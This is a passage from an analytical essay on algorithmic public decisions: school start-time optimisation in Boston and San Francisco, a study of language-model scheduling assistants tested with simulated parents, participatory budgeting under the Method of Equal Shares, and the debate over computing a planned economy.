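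The photograph alone is not enough to establish who objected. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan. They argued that lower-income households have less flexibility and would find the new hours harder to manage. Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reported that the NAACP and other groups expected the changes to disproportionately harm families of color. Both sides could call their position equitable because the district's analysis counted how many children in each group would get the popular hours, while these critics were concerned with how hard it would be for families to rearrange their days. A move to 7:15 may be harder on a parent with a fixed shift than on a salaried parent.

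Short notice made matters worse in Boston, where parents had nine months to rearrange their lives and no chance to comment on the hours before the announcement. But it cannot be the main explanation, because San Francisco settled its new hours in April 2021 and introduced them four months later, in August.

Ito and Goodman both regret that families could not explore the model. The Globe later published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the trade-offs among cost, parents' preferences and student health, which Ito thinks would have been extremely useful from the start. Goodman would also let families see how a change at one school would affect the rest of the system. The district offered neither tool, though Goodman acknowledges that the new hours may have been unacceptable to too many families however well the district explained them.

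### A spreadsheet in San Francisco

California passed a law in 2019 that bars middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. San Francisco's schools had used as many as 18 different start times before the Covid-19 pandemic. The district had to comply by autumn 2022, and in December 2020 its chief of operations contacted Delarue, who then worked on the problem with Martin and Zhen Lian. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the three call their approach *interactive optimisation*, in which people see computed options, change their demands and compute again.

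The researchers gave up some precision to make this possible. They replaced the detailed calculation of bus costs for each timetable with a much simpler estimate, which let the software produce a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had needed in Boston. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, quotes him as saying they aimed for solutions that were "good enough" and would not blow up the bus budget. Because the bus costs were rough estimates, even an optimality gap of zero would prove only that no timetable had a lower estimated cost.

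With this program, the team narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables. They then gave policymakers a Google spreadsheet in which each ticked box added a constraint, and the tool returned the best options that met them all. An official could, for example, require one school to avoid the earliest slot, see how that changed the buses, and untick the box if the effect was too great. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), users could also see how much each option disrupted existing routines. Boston's families had learned how much their new timetable would disrupt their routines only after the vote.

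The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, for its 133 schools. The state law allowed only schools for younger children to start at 7:50. The new hours also let many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. A computed timetable could easily lack this benefit unless someone who knew the schools asked for it. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport.

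### Why easier exploration can matter more than faster computing

Officials and researchers depend on each other at every step of developing a tool like this. Lian, in an abstract for a talk on *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, calls this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma". Researchers don't know enough about the aims and limits to solve the problem alone, so they have to learn them from policymakers, who cannot solve it themselves. Officials often discover what they want only by seeing a timetable they dislike, and researchers cannot improve it until officials say what is wrong.

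Lian, Delarue and Martin built a mathematical model of two teams in this position and concluded that reducing the teams' dependence on each other helps more than making either team faster.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose officials need two weeks to discuss a set of timetables and agree on new demands, and the researchers then need two weeks to turn those demands into a new set. Each round takes four weeks, or three if either team doubles its speed. But if the officials can get new timetables from a spreadsheet during their own meetings, a round takes two weeks. Cutting the computing time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds saves almost nothing while the officials still have to send each request to the researchers and wait.

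Speed mattered because few people would explore a spreadsheet that took half an hour to calculate each result. The researchers needed a fast algorithm to build a tool that officials could use on their own. Their advice to invest in better tools before faster algorithms makes most sense for a district whose software is already fast enough.

The model also assumes that both teams share a goal. That may be true of a school district and its consultants, but Boston's district and the parents at the Mendell agreed about teenagers' sleep and disagreed about who should bear the burden of improving it. So the model can explain how officials reach a timetable they are willing to defend, but not whether families will accept it.

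Officials may also make demands that cannot all be met. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo used a similar method to draw zones in San Francisco within which families may choose a school. No map could satisfy all of the district's ideal constraints, which included exact racial balance between zones, so the researchers worked with district staff to find out which constraints could be relaxed. The school board had already approved zones in December 2020 without fixing any boundaries, much as Boston's committee approved a policy before the public saw the school hours.

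### Did parents use the tool?

Accounts differ on who used San Francisco's spreadsheet. A later study co-written by Martin lists principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators among the users, but the abstract of the paper he wrote with Lian and Delarue on the project mentions only policymakers. Darden describes policymakers ticking the boxes, INFORMS says district leaders explored the options, and the journal's editors also refer to policymakers in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Most likely officials used the tool and parents had at most an indirect say.

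If so, the San Francisco case supports the claim that officials who can try many timetables are more likely to find one that avoids the worst harms, but it does not test Ito and Goodman's proposal that Boston let families explore the model themselves. The influence of San Francisco's families would then have depended on how well the officials knew and represented their concerns.

The researchers also cite a 2022 survey, taken a year after the change, as evidence that the approach worked. They describe a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the new hours. A student poster on the results, by Patel (2023), in *Surprise?*, lists 6,304 responses, 531 of them blank on the main question, so the larger figure may be the number of people the district asked. The average answer was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), a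 little above neutral.

Average scores differed widely between groups. Parents who got their first choice, apparently of the three start times, gave an average of 4.09, while those who got their second gave 2.73 and those who got their third gave 1.84. Averages were 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African American respondents. At some schools, fewer than one in ten people replied. Patel reweighted the answers to match the make-up of the district, as the Winston-Salem team did with its survey, and the overall average changed by no more than 0.04.

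These figures measure whether people liked their hours. Someone with a third-choice start time may dislike it and still think the district decided properly, but they could not say so in answering the question. Answers about satisfaction are therefore weak evidence of perceived legitimacy.

The poster also reports that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute a school's start moved later, or almost a full point for half an hour. Boston's parents had protested about starts that were too early. Both reactions fit the preference in Boston's survey for a start between 8:00 and 8:30. Those times suit many working parents, but starting every school then would require far more buses.

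### How much the two cities can prove

Much besides the software separated the two cases.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools given new hours | 105 of 125 | all 133 |
| Reason for the change | the district's own policy | a state law |
| Schools when the district chose the hours | open | teaching online |
| Earliest new start | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Time to compute a timetable | about 30 minutes | tens of seconds |
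| Notice to families | nine months | about four months |
| Bus savings from the new hours, per year | $12–15 million, projected | nearly $5.5 million |

California's start-time law mattered because it removed the option of leaving school hours unchanged. Opponents of Boston's new timetable could ask to keep the old hours, and they succeeded. In San Francisco, any high school that started before 8:30 had to adopt a later start by 2022, so the argument was about which new timetable to choose. The law also let local officials present the change as a legal duty.

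The pandemic may have mattered as much. Children were learning at home in the 2020–21 school year, and the district planned to reopen in autumn 2021. Delarue called this a chance to start with a clean slate. Many families had already lost their routines of after-school care and shared lifts, so changing start times disrupted fewer arrangements. That advantage would be hard to repeat in an ordinary year.

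San Francisco also used a narrower range of start times. A school that had started at 9:30 could move at most 100 minutes earlier there, while Boston's plan moved some schools from 9:30 to 7:15, which is 135 minutes earlier. San Francisco's limit came from the choice of allowed start times, which people can make with or without an interactive tool. Boston could have ruled out 7:15 in 2017, though it would have needed more buses.

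Most of the published account of San Francisco also comes from the people who built the tool, through their paper, their universities and their professional society. They had good access, and they admit that their earlier work in Boston failed, but they have an interest in crediting the method. A comparison of two cities also cannot separate the method's effect from the effects of the law and the closure. A fairer test would be to study a district that changed its hours with such a tool in a normal year, without a legal deadline.

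### Language models as optimisation assistants

A spreadsheet lets people set only the preferences its designers anticipated. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied whether people could instead describe what they want to a *language model*, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would then set up and solve the optimisation problem. In the paper's example, a middle school principal might ask for a plan that weights student numbers twice as heavily as stability. More likely, the principal would say that families care a lot about not moving to an earlier start, and the model would have to translate that into an objective and constraints.

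The study used a simplified version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and 5,857 students. Each school could start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, giving 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables. The aims were to spread students across the three slots, as a stand-in for bus costs, and to change current hours as little as possible. Individual users could also have other preferences.

Testing such an assistant on real principals and parents would be slow and expensive, so the researchers also used language models to play the people. They gave each simulated person a hidden *utility function*, a formula that scores every possible timetable according to that person's preferences. The simulated people talked as a parent or principal might, in different styles and with different degrees of insight into their own wishes. The researchers could then check the chosen timetable against the hidden scores.

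In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations, the assistant found the best timetable for the simulated person 65% of the time when the two could go back and forth, and 17% of the time in a single exchange, even when the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at the start. Seeing a proposal evidently helps people state demands they left out of their first request, as it did for officials in San Francisco. Even with back-and-forth, the assistant missed the best timetable about a third of the time, although some of the timetables it chose may have been nearly as good.

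Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs. General-purpose chatbots sometimes worked through timetables one by one instead of using optimisation software, asked questions inefficiently, or wrote code with errors that nobody would notice. Assistants with instructions and tools for this problem reached better solutions in fewer exchanges. The gap narrowed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the newest model compared, and may be smaller with the stronger models released since. Hidden code errors would be the most worrying fault in public use, because a parent told that a plan is impossible could not easily tell whether the buses or a programming mistake ruled it out.

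### What a simulated parent cannot agree to

Simulated people are useful for testing an assistant before real people use it. A district could run thousands of conversations to see whether the assistant ignores users who express themselves vaguely, or serves transport staff better than parents, and repeat the test after every update. Volunteers could not do this at the same scale, and the hidden scores allow an exact count of mistakes.

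The method works because the researchers fix each simulated person's preferences beforehand. Real people may form their preferences during the process, as some of the Pittsburgh food volunteers did, or change them after hearing from a neighbour. A designer who had not heard from families at the Henderson might never have included a simulated parent who needs two hours to get a child out of the house.

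A simulated parent also cannot consent for real families. It can end a conversation by accepting a timetable, but nobody has to live by that timetable, and no real family has authorised the program to speak on its behalf. A high success rate is evidence that the assistant understands what users tell it, but it gives a real family no reason to accept hours it dislikes.

The study also scored each conversation against one person's preferences. If ten principals each used the assistant to find the timetable that suited them best, they could end up with ten different timetables, and the district would still have to choose one. The Boston dispute was about that choice, because hours that suited many high school families had badly disrupted younger children's mornings.

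## Can voters accept a budgeting rule they cannot work out by hand?

When ten principals each want a different timetable, they usually settle on one by voting, and the rule that turns votes into a result is itself an algorithm. Anyone who can count can check an ordinary election. Since 2023, a few towns in Poland and Switzerland have divided public money by a rule that treats minorities better but that hardly anyone could work out by hand.

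Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989. Europe had more than 5,000 schemes by 2019, according to *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). Typically, a city sets aside a sum of money and invites proposals. Staff remove those that are unlawful or impractical and publish the cost of the rest, and residents then vote. Ballots vary between cities. For example, Warsaw let residents approve up to 15 projects, Gdańsk gave them five points to distribute, and Kraków asked them to rank three projects, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023).

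### The greedy rule and Equal Shares, worked by hand

Most cities then apply the greedy rule. Staff list the projects in order of votes and fund them from the top, skipping any that cost more than the money left. Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six live in the east and approve a park and a road, which cost 50 each. Four live in the west and approve a garden, which costs 40. The greedy rule funds the park and the road, and the west, with 40% of the voters, gets nothing. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025) point out in *Streamlining Equal Shares* that a bloc of 51% of voters can control the entire budget in this way.

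The computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron, later with Grzegorz Pierczyński, devised the Method of Equal Shares to prevent this. It divides the money among the voters on paper and lets them pay only for projects they approve:

1. Each of the ten voters receives 10.
2. The park and the road have the most votes, six each. Suppose that the park wins the tie. Its six supporters pay 8.33 each and have 1.67 left.
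3. The road's supporters are the same six people. They now have 10 between them, so they cannot pay 50.
4. The four western voters pay 10 each, and the rule funds the garden.
5. Nobody can afford anything else, so the count ends with 10 unspent.

Ballots in real elections overlap, which adds a complication. Suppose that one eastern voter had also approved the garden. After paying for the park she has 1.67 left, so she puts in all of it and the four western voters pay 9.58 each. The rule looks for the full payment *x* that makes the sums come out:

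cost = sum over supporters of the smaller of *x* and the money they have left

It then divides the cost by *x* to get the project's *effective votes*. Here that is 40 ÷ 9.58, or about 4.17, so the eastern voter's support counts as roughly a sixth of a vote. In each round, the rule funds the affordable project with the most effective votes. If voters give points instead of ticks, supporters pay in proportion to their points.

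The method provably satisfies a guarantee called *extended justified representation*. It applies to any group of voters and any set of projects that all of them approve. If the group's proportional share of the budget would pay for the whole set, at least one member must approve at least as many of the funded projects as the set contains. The four western voters are entitled to 40, which pays for the garden, so at least one of them must get a project they approve. The greedy result violates this guarantee. The guarantee covers only one member of each group, and when benefit is measured by money spent, as is usual in city elections, the method may fall short of it by one project.

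A defender of the greedy rule can reply that six people wanted the road and only four wanted the garden. Majorities in parliaments often get their way on everything, and few people think that makes a parliament illegitimate. But a budget can be divided, whereas a Boston school could not open at two different times to suit two groups of families. It is harder to justify giving the majority both of its projects when the same budget could fund the majority's park and the minority's garden.

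### Three elections in 2023

| | Wieliczka, Poland | Aarau, Switzerland | Świecie, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April | June | September |
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 złoty |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 or 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Ballot | approve any number of projects | 10 points over at least three projects | approve at least three projects |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
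| Winners | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Winners under the greedy rule | 23 | 7 | 9 |

Wieliczka was the first place to use Equal Shares. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, by Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), compares the result with what the greedy rule would have produced from the same ballots. The team included the method's three inventors. Under Equal Shares, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had approved, compared with 28% under the greedy rule. No resident lived more than 3.4 km from a winning project, compared with 6.1 km under the greedy rule, which would have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. These comparisons assume that people would have voted the same way under either rule, which is plausible for a first election, before anyone had learned to adapt.

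The gains left some popular projects without funding. An educational path costing 100,000 złoty received 496 votes, the seventh most, but lost. Its supporters together had 93,900 złoty left after many of them had helped pay for more popular projects.

Half of Wieliczka's voters, 3,328 people, backed only one project. If that project lost, their money went unused. Świecie therefore required voters to approve at least three, according to *Świecie 2023*, a page by the method's promoters. This gives the rule more approvals to use, but it can hurt a voter who cares about only one project. The two others she has to approve may win first and use some of her money, leaving too little for the one she wanted.

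Świecie also barred any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project would have taken 48.2% of the budget, so it needed support from 16.1% of voters. It had 14.7%, and the town excluded it before the count.

In Aarau, "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with points from a third of the voters, but it would have taken 40% of the budget and was not funded under Equal Shares. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that the greedy rule would have funded it and chosen only city-wide projects and ones in the central district, while Equal Shares funded projects in every district. The organisers had told residents in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. This may be why the projects proposed in Aarau took up, on average, about half as large a share of the budget as those in 345 earlier elections elsewhere. If so, the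 voting rule influenced what residents proposed before anyone voted.

Pournaras and colleagues, who helped to design Aarau's process, count 1,703 voters, while *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* and Yang and colleagues give about 1,800, which looks like a rounded figure. Of the 1,703, only 1,330 lived in the town, about 6% of its population. Equal Shares divides the budget equally only among those who vote. By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 winning projects were complete, five had extensions, and three had proved unworkable.

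Later uses are harder to trace. By 2025, Kraiczy and colleagues also listed Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands as users of the rule. In Winterthur, a committee that distributes a private foundation's money used it. Aarau plans to repeat its vote. *Election Results*, the list kept by the method's promoters, still includes only the three elections of 2023, so it does not show whether Wieliczka and Świecie have kept the rule.

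### Unspent money and imaginary money

The ten-voter example left a tenth of the budget unspent, and real elections leave much more. In *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending*, Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues (2024) ran the rule on records of real votes and found that it spent only 45% of the budget on average. The rest stays with voters when the remaining projects they support cannot raise enough money. Residents understandably object when money goes unspent while their projects go unfunded, and many governments cut the next budget of an office that underspends.

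Towns therefore add a *completion rule*. The usual one gives every voter one more imaginary unit of currency, reruns the whole count, and repeats this until the winning projects cost more than the real budget. The last result within the budget stands. In Wieliczka, the program raised each voter's share 161 times, from the true share of about 152 złoty to 312.84 złoty. Voters then held over 2 million złoty on paper to choose 1 million złoty's worth of projects.

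The arithmetic is simple, but there is far too much of it to do by hand. Kraiczy and colleagues argue that the approach is no harder to understand than the basic method, because everyone still has equal spending power and still pays only for projects they support. That is true of the idea, but the result is harder to anticipate. In the ten-voter example, raising each share from 10 to 16 changes nothing. At 17, the eastern voters can afford the road as well, but the three winners cost 140, which exceeds the budget of 100, so the outcome reverts to the park and the garden, with 10 still unspent.

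The procedure can also stop too early. In a real election that Kraiczy and colleagues examined, it stopped with less than 15% of the budget spent because an expensive asphalt project became affordable and took the total over the limit. If it had kept going, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt and the winners would have used 60%. The size of each step matters too, since one more US dollar per voter is a much larger change than one more Indonesian rupiah. Kraiczy and colleagues propose a simpler variant of the method and a completion rule that jumps to the next amount at which anything changes.

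Some versions of the method of equal shares end by spending the leftover money on projects in order of votes, as the greedy rule does. Pournaras and colleagues report that Aarau used one of these, while *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* names the version without that last step. A resident who wanted to repeat the count would have to find out which account is right.

The guarantee itself creates a different difficulty. In 2020, the Helenka district of the Polish city of Zabrze had a budget of 310,000 and two proposed projects. A sports ground costing the whole budget had 403 supporters, and a plant sculpture costing 6,000 had 11. Equal Shares would have entitled those 11 of the 414 voters to about 8,200, so it would have had to fund the sculpture. The remaining money would not have covered the sports ground, and about 97% of the voters would have got nothing.

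Equal Shares can be repaired in several ways. Wieliczka and Świecie compared its result with the greedy one before declaring winners, so that the greedy result would stand if more ballots favoured it. A town can also cap the cost of projects. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, who include Skowron, one of the method's inventors, saw no such case where every project cost less than 30% of the budget. They propose instead to let supporters overspend their shares within limits. Under their variant, a project that needs the whole budget beats a small rival once about 62% of voters back it. Each repair is reasonable, but each makes "everyone gets an equal share" a less complete description of the rule.

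### What voters thought of it

The most detailed evidence comes from Aarau. Pournaras and colleagues surveyed 3,592 people before the vote and 808 of them again afterwards. Beforehand, 54% preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule and 45% thought it fairer. Afterwards, 80% preferred it and 89% thought it fairer. Even supporters of the bees' paradise tended to think Equal Shares was fairer.

The jump is less impressive than it looks. The first survey asked about an invented election, while the second showed people the real winners under each rule, 17 against 7. Much of the change may reflect that comparison rather than the experience of voting. The second survey also reached only people who had left an email address, who were probably more interested than most. When the researchers asked about the rule's drawback, only 41% thought it fair that popular projects are harder to fund under Equal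 Shares.

About 53% of respondents said they understood how the method calculates the winners. Adding an explanation of the method to its results raised support by only about five percentage points. Most of those who came to prefer the method were apparently persuaded by its results.

Pournaras and colleagues associate switching towards Equal Shares with altruism and a willingness to compromise, and switching away from it with self-interest, mistrust and "democratic backsliding". These labels are slanted. People who moved towards the greedy rule were more likely to have backed the bees' paradise and to have got little from the outcome. A voter whose project had the third most support and still lost can object to the rule without being less committed to democracy.

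Yang and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled study in a laboratory. In March 2023, 180 students at Zurich's two universities voted on 24 fictional projects in the city. They then saw two outcomes, labelled only A and B, which the greedy rule and Equal Shares had produced for 200 simulated voters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the Equal Shares outcome 3.61 for fairness and the greedy outcome 2.99, and 87% rated the Equal Shares outcome fairer. They were also more satisfied with it, by 3.44 to 2.83. Students who got more of their own choices from the greedy outcome tended to think it fairer, but there was no significant link of this kind for Equal Shares.

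The students then received one of three explanations. Some read how each rule works, some saw how much the simulated voters had got, and some saw how the money was divided among districts and types of project. The fairness rating of Equal Shares rose in all three groups, and it rose most, by about half a point, among those who had read how it works. That group trusted Equal Shares more than the greedy rule, although only 49% said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87% for the greedy rule.

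The participants were students who had no real projects at stake, and half of them judged a mock election designed to be polarised, where the two rules differ most. Peters, one of the method's inventors, co-wrote the study.

The reactions of people who actually lose matter more for legitimacy, and the findings on them are less encouraging. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Fricker, Wellings, Zai and colleagues, 2024) draws on four Swiss studies. People saw Equal Shares as fairer than the greedy rule, and the perceived fairness of the process mattered both in routine decisions and in participatory budgeting. But a fair process could not fully make up for an outcome people disliked. The lead author, Regula Hänggli Fricker, also co-wrote the Aarau and Zurich studies, so the three do not independently confirm one another. All of them measure perceived legitimacy,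 and they compare one algorithm with another, not an algorithm with a human decision-maker.

### Boehmer's dilemma

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance* (2024), the computer scientist Niclas Boehmer accepts that Equal Shares makes provably fairer decisions than the greedy rule. But he thinks citizens may lose trust in the process because they cannot easily check the results, see how their votes affected the outcome, or even work out how best to vote. He mentions that a losing project might have won if one of its own supporters had not voted.

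This can happen in a small invented election with eight voters and a budget of 80. Each voter gets an equal share of 10, and ties go to the cheaper project.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 40 | Ida, Jon, Kim, Leo, Mia |
| Pool | 50 | Leo, Mia, Ned, Oto, Pia |
| Playground | 30 | Ned, Oto, Pia |
| Bus shelter | 20 | Ida, Jon, Kim |

If everyone votes, the library ties with the pool and wins because it is cheaper. Its five supporters pay 8 each. The pool can no longer raise 50, so Ned, Oto and Pia pay for the playground. Ida, Jon and Kim have 6 left between them, and the bus shelter loses.

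If Ida stays at home, the other seven have 11.43 each. The pool now leads the library by five votes to four, so the rule funds the pool first. Its supporters pay 10 each, and the library can no longer raise 40. Jon and Kim still have all their money and pay 10 each for the bus shelter. When Ida voted, her support for the library committed Jon's and Kim's money to the library, so the bus shelter lost even though she had voted for it too.

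Under the greedy rule too, a voter who backs two projects can push the more expensive one far enough up the list to crowd out the other. But she can see what happened from a single list of vote totals, whereas under Equal Shares she would need to know who else voted for what.

Boehmer suggests that citizens should not have to follow the computation. A result could come with an explanation that works as a "verification code", something people can check without knowing how the computer found the answer. Equal Shares can supply one through a property called *priceability*. Officials publish how much each voter paid for each project, and anyone can test the list. In the ten-voter example it looks like this:

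| | Park | Garden | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six eastern voters | 8.33 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Each of the four western voters | 0 | 10 | 0 |

No voter has paid more than 10, or paid for a project they did not approve. The payments cover the cost of both winners. The road's supporters have only 10 left, so no losing project's supporters could have paid for it with their remaining money. The greedy result fails the test because the six eastern voters would have to pay 100 and have only 60.

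The test checks fairness well but honesty less well. The road and the garden would pass it too, so it cannot show whether an official who preferred the road broke the tie in its favour. Completion weakens the test further, because the payments then come out of imaginary money and any project bought in a final greedy step has no supporters paying for it. Publishing individual payments would also risk exposing how people voted.

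Boehmer's more modest proposal is to publish margins, as Wieliczka did. There, Flis and colleagues gave every project a percentage showing how close it came to winning and explained several defeats in plain language. An outdoor "green lesson" costing 50,000 złoty reached 99%. After paying for other projects, its 376 supporters had 49,998 złoty left, two złoty too few. A list of winners alone would not have shown them how close the project came.

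### Retracing the count

The town's residents could also read a round-by-round account, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023). It begins with a test that anyone can do: multiply a project's votes by 312.84 złoty and compare the result with its cost. A plan to restore a pond had 196 votes, so its supporters held 61,316 złoty, less than its cost of 78,000. This test alone rules out 21 of the 34 losing projects.

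The other 13 projects lost because their supporters had spent their money on other projects, which is harder to follow. The account gives each project's effective votes and its supporters' remaining money in every round, but nobody can reproduce those figures from vote totals because they depend on which people voted for which combinations of projects. Readers must also take on trust the endowment of 312.84 złoty, which, according to a footnote, was "determined by a computer program".

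Publishing the figures still lets outsiders catch problems. The 720 supporters of the most popular project hold 225,242 złoty (312.84 each) in the opening test, but 227,402 złoty (315.84 each) in the first round. The other projects show the same difference of three złoty per voter. This may be only a printing slip from a different run of the program. But the "green lesson" fell short by two złoty in total, so three more per voter could matter, and according to the account, even 313.84 each would have pushed the winners over budget. A resident can find the discrepancy with a calculator, but settling whether it affected the result requires the ballots and a computer.

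Experts also misread such results. Pournaras and colleagues write that the project with the second most votes in Wieliczka was not funded, but the published list shows that the six projects with the most votes all received funding.

It is reasonable to rely on the ballots and a computer to check the result. Equal Shares has no secret weights and learns nothing from past data, so two people who run the same version on the same ballots will get the same winners. If a town publishes anonymous ballots, the exact completion rule and the tie-breaking method, a local newspaper or a defeated applicant can have the count repeated. This would go a long way towards meeting Lazar's publicity requirement, even if most residents never checked the count. Small towns would need to take care when publishing ballots, because a rare combination of choices could identify a voter.

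### Receipts in Winterthur

Winterthur gave committee members an account of their own part in the result. The organisers had recruited 38 residents by lot and paid them 500 francs each. In March 2025, the committee used a modified version of Equal Shares to divide about 380,000 francs among 43 of 121 cultural proposals. Half of the money followed the members' individual votes, and half followed the points that small groups had awarded for eight values, such as curiosity and support for newcomers. Afterwards, members got voting receipts that showed their own spending and how much of each winning project's cost had come from individuals and from the groups. One puppet theatre's bicycle tour would not have been funded without both sources of support.

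Of the 36 members who attended the decision day, 32 answered a survey, and 30 of those were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part in choosing the projects. Their understanding was more uneven. One member found the final results "not particularly comprehensible", and another wanted a better explanation of the software. A third did not quite understand the method but was glad "that somehow everything was taken into account". Some members voted tactically, as Boehmer would expect. One dropped every project that the groups had already backed heavily, and another stopped giving votes to personal favourites.

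The organisers had revealed the results at the end of a long day, leaving little time to study the receipts. *Komitee Equal Shares*, whose authors helped to run the process, concludes that trust in the principle of balance can matter as much as detailed understanding. That may be true of 38 people who had spent months together, chosen the values and set the weights themselves, but Wieliczka's 6,586 voters had no such history with the rule. A receipt is also most useful to people whose projects won. Supporters of a losing project need to know what their fellow supporters bought instead, which a personal receipt does not show.

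A year earlier, in 2024, the committee had tried a simpler process in which Equal Shares allocated only half of the money, based on online votes, and the members reviewed the computed list at a meeting. They made one small change to a budget and approved the rest. Voters in Wieliczka and Aarau had no such power to review the result, which was final unless a project proved unworkable.

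## Could a population approve a plan for a whole economy?

A resident of Wieliczka who had the ballots and a computer could repeat the count that divided a million złoty. A plan for a whole economy would set how much of every product each factory makes and where it goes. Nobody could read all of such a plan, let alone repeat the calculation, so people would have to approve it without knowing most of what it contained.

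Economists have argued for about a century over whether it is possible to plan a whole economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) traces the dispute to Ludwig von Mises, who held that without markets in machines and materials, planners would have no prices to compare ways of making things. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them when shortages or surpluses appeared. Friedrich Hayek then shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge, arguing that what planners need to know is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing.

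### Kantorovich's planning problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich turned planning into a problem that an algorithm could solve. Planners list the resources they have, what each product uses, and a weight for the value of each product. They then look for the mix of outputs that has the highest total value and can be made with those resources. If making twice as much always takes twice the resources, the problem is called a *linear programme*.

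Suppose a workshop has 120 metres of cloth and 80 hours of labour. A towel takes two metres and an hour, and a nappy takes one metre and an hour. The best plan depends on how many nappies a towel is worth.

| Plan | Cloth used | Hours used | Best if one towel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 towels, no nappies | 120 | 60 | more than two nappies |
| 40 towels, 40 nappies | 120 | 80 | between one and two nappies |
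| No towels, 80 nappies | 80 | 80 | less than one nappy |

Kantorovich avoided stating these weights by letting planners fix the proportions of the output, which he called a "given assortment", and make as much as possible in those proportions. If the planners want three nappies for every towel, the workshop can make 20 towels and 60 nappies in the hours available. If they want equal numbers, it can make 40 of each. But someone still has to choose the ratio, and that is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

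The solution also gives each resource a *shadow price*, the value that one more unit of it would add. If a towel is worth one and a half nappies, an extra metre of cloth lets the workshop make one more towel and one fewer nappy, so the metre is worth half a nappy. In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, the economists around Kantorovich hope to run the Soviet economy by computing such prices and letting factories trade at them.

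### A thousand years of computing

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) considered that hope in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, an essay on the novel. He argued that planning a whole economy faces two obstacles, one computational and one political.

For the best methods then available, the guaranteed limit on the number of steps grew in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

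Here *n* is the number of variables, *m* is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, computing time grows as the 3.5th power of the problem's size. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million. A plan must also account for where each product is, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand places, which Shalizi thought a very low figure, the plan has 12 billion variables. Good software in 2012 needed a few minutes to solve a problem with 12 million variables. If it needed only one second, as Shalizi generously assumed, the full plan would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

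Accepting a less accurate plan would save little time, because computing time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. If a plan within one part in a million of the optimum takes a thousand years, one within a part in a thousand takes 500 years, and one within a tenth takes about 170. San Francisco's researchers sped up their calculation by simplifying how they estimated bus costs. National planners could also simplify, by lumping products or places together, but the plan might then send coats meant for Moscow to Smolensk.

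Shalizi considered other ways to make the plan easier to compute. Computing only the prices is as hard as computing the plan, as far as anyone knows. Splitting the economy into separate problems fails because every industry draws on the same supply of labour. Planners who ignored such links could give each computer its own part of the economy, but each part would then behave much like a firm. Fixed costs also make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a good deal even when it is empty, so the problem is no longer linear, and no general method solves such problems efficiently.

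### Cockshott's shortcut

In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990), Paul Cockshott argued that planners could take advantage of the fact that a typical product needs perhaps hundreds of direct inputs, not millions. A table of which products go into which others is therefore almost entirely blank. Storing only the filled entries for a plan of the Soviet economy would have required a few million dollars' worth of memory at the prices of the time, compared with around $100 billion for the full table.

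Cockshott's program starts by distributing stocks of materials and machines at random among the industries that use them. It scores each product by how far its output is from a target, moves resources from the best-supplied industries to the worst-supplied, and repeats until the scores barely improve. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of products. In tests on invented economies, a slow computer balanced 3,705 industries in just over 320 seconds. Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later argued for a planned economy at length in their book *Towards a New Socialism*.

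Cockshott's method starts from targets that someone else has set and assumes that there is only one way to make each product. Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that the method therefore adds up the resources a plan needs, which is far easier than choosing the plan. Choosing a plan involves deciding, for example, whether a factory should make nappies from cotton or synthetic fibre, which depends on how much planners value cotton compared with oil.

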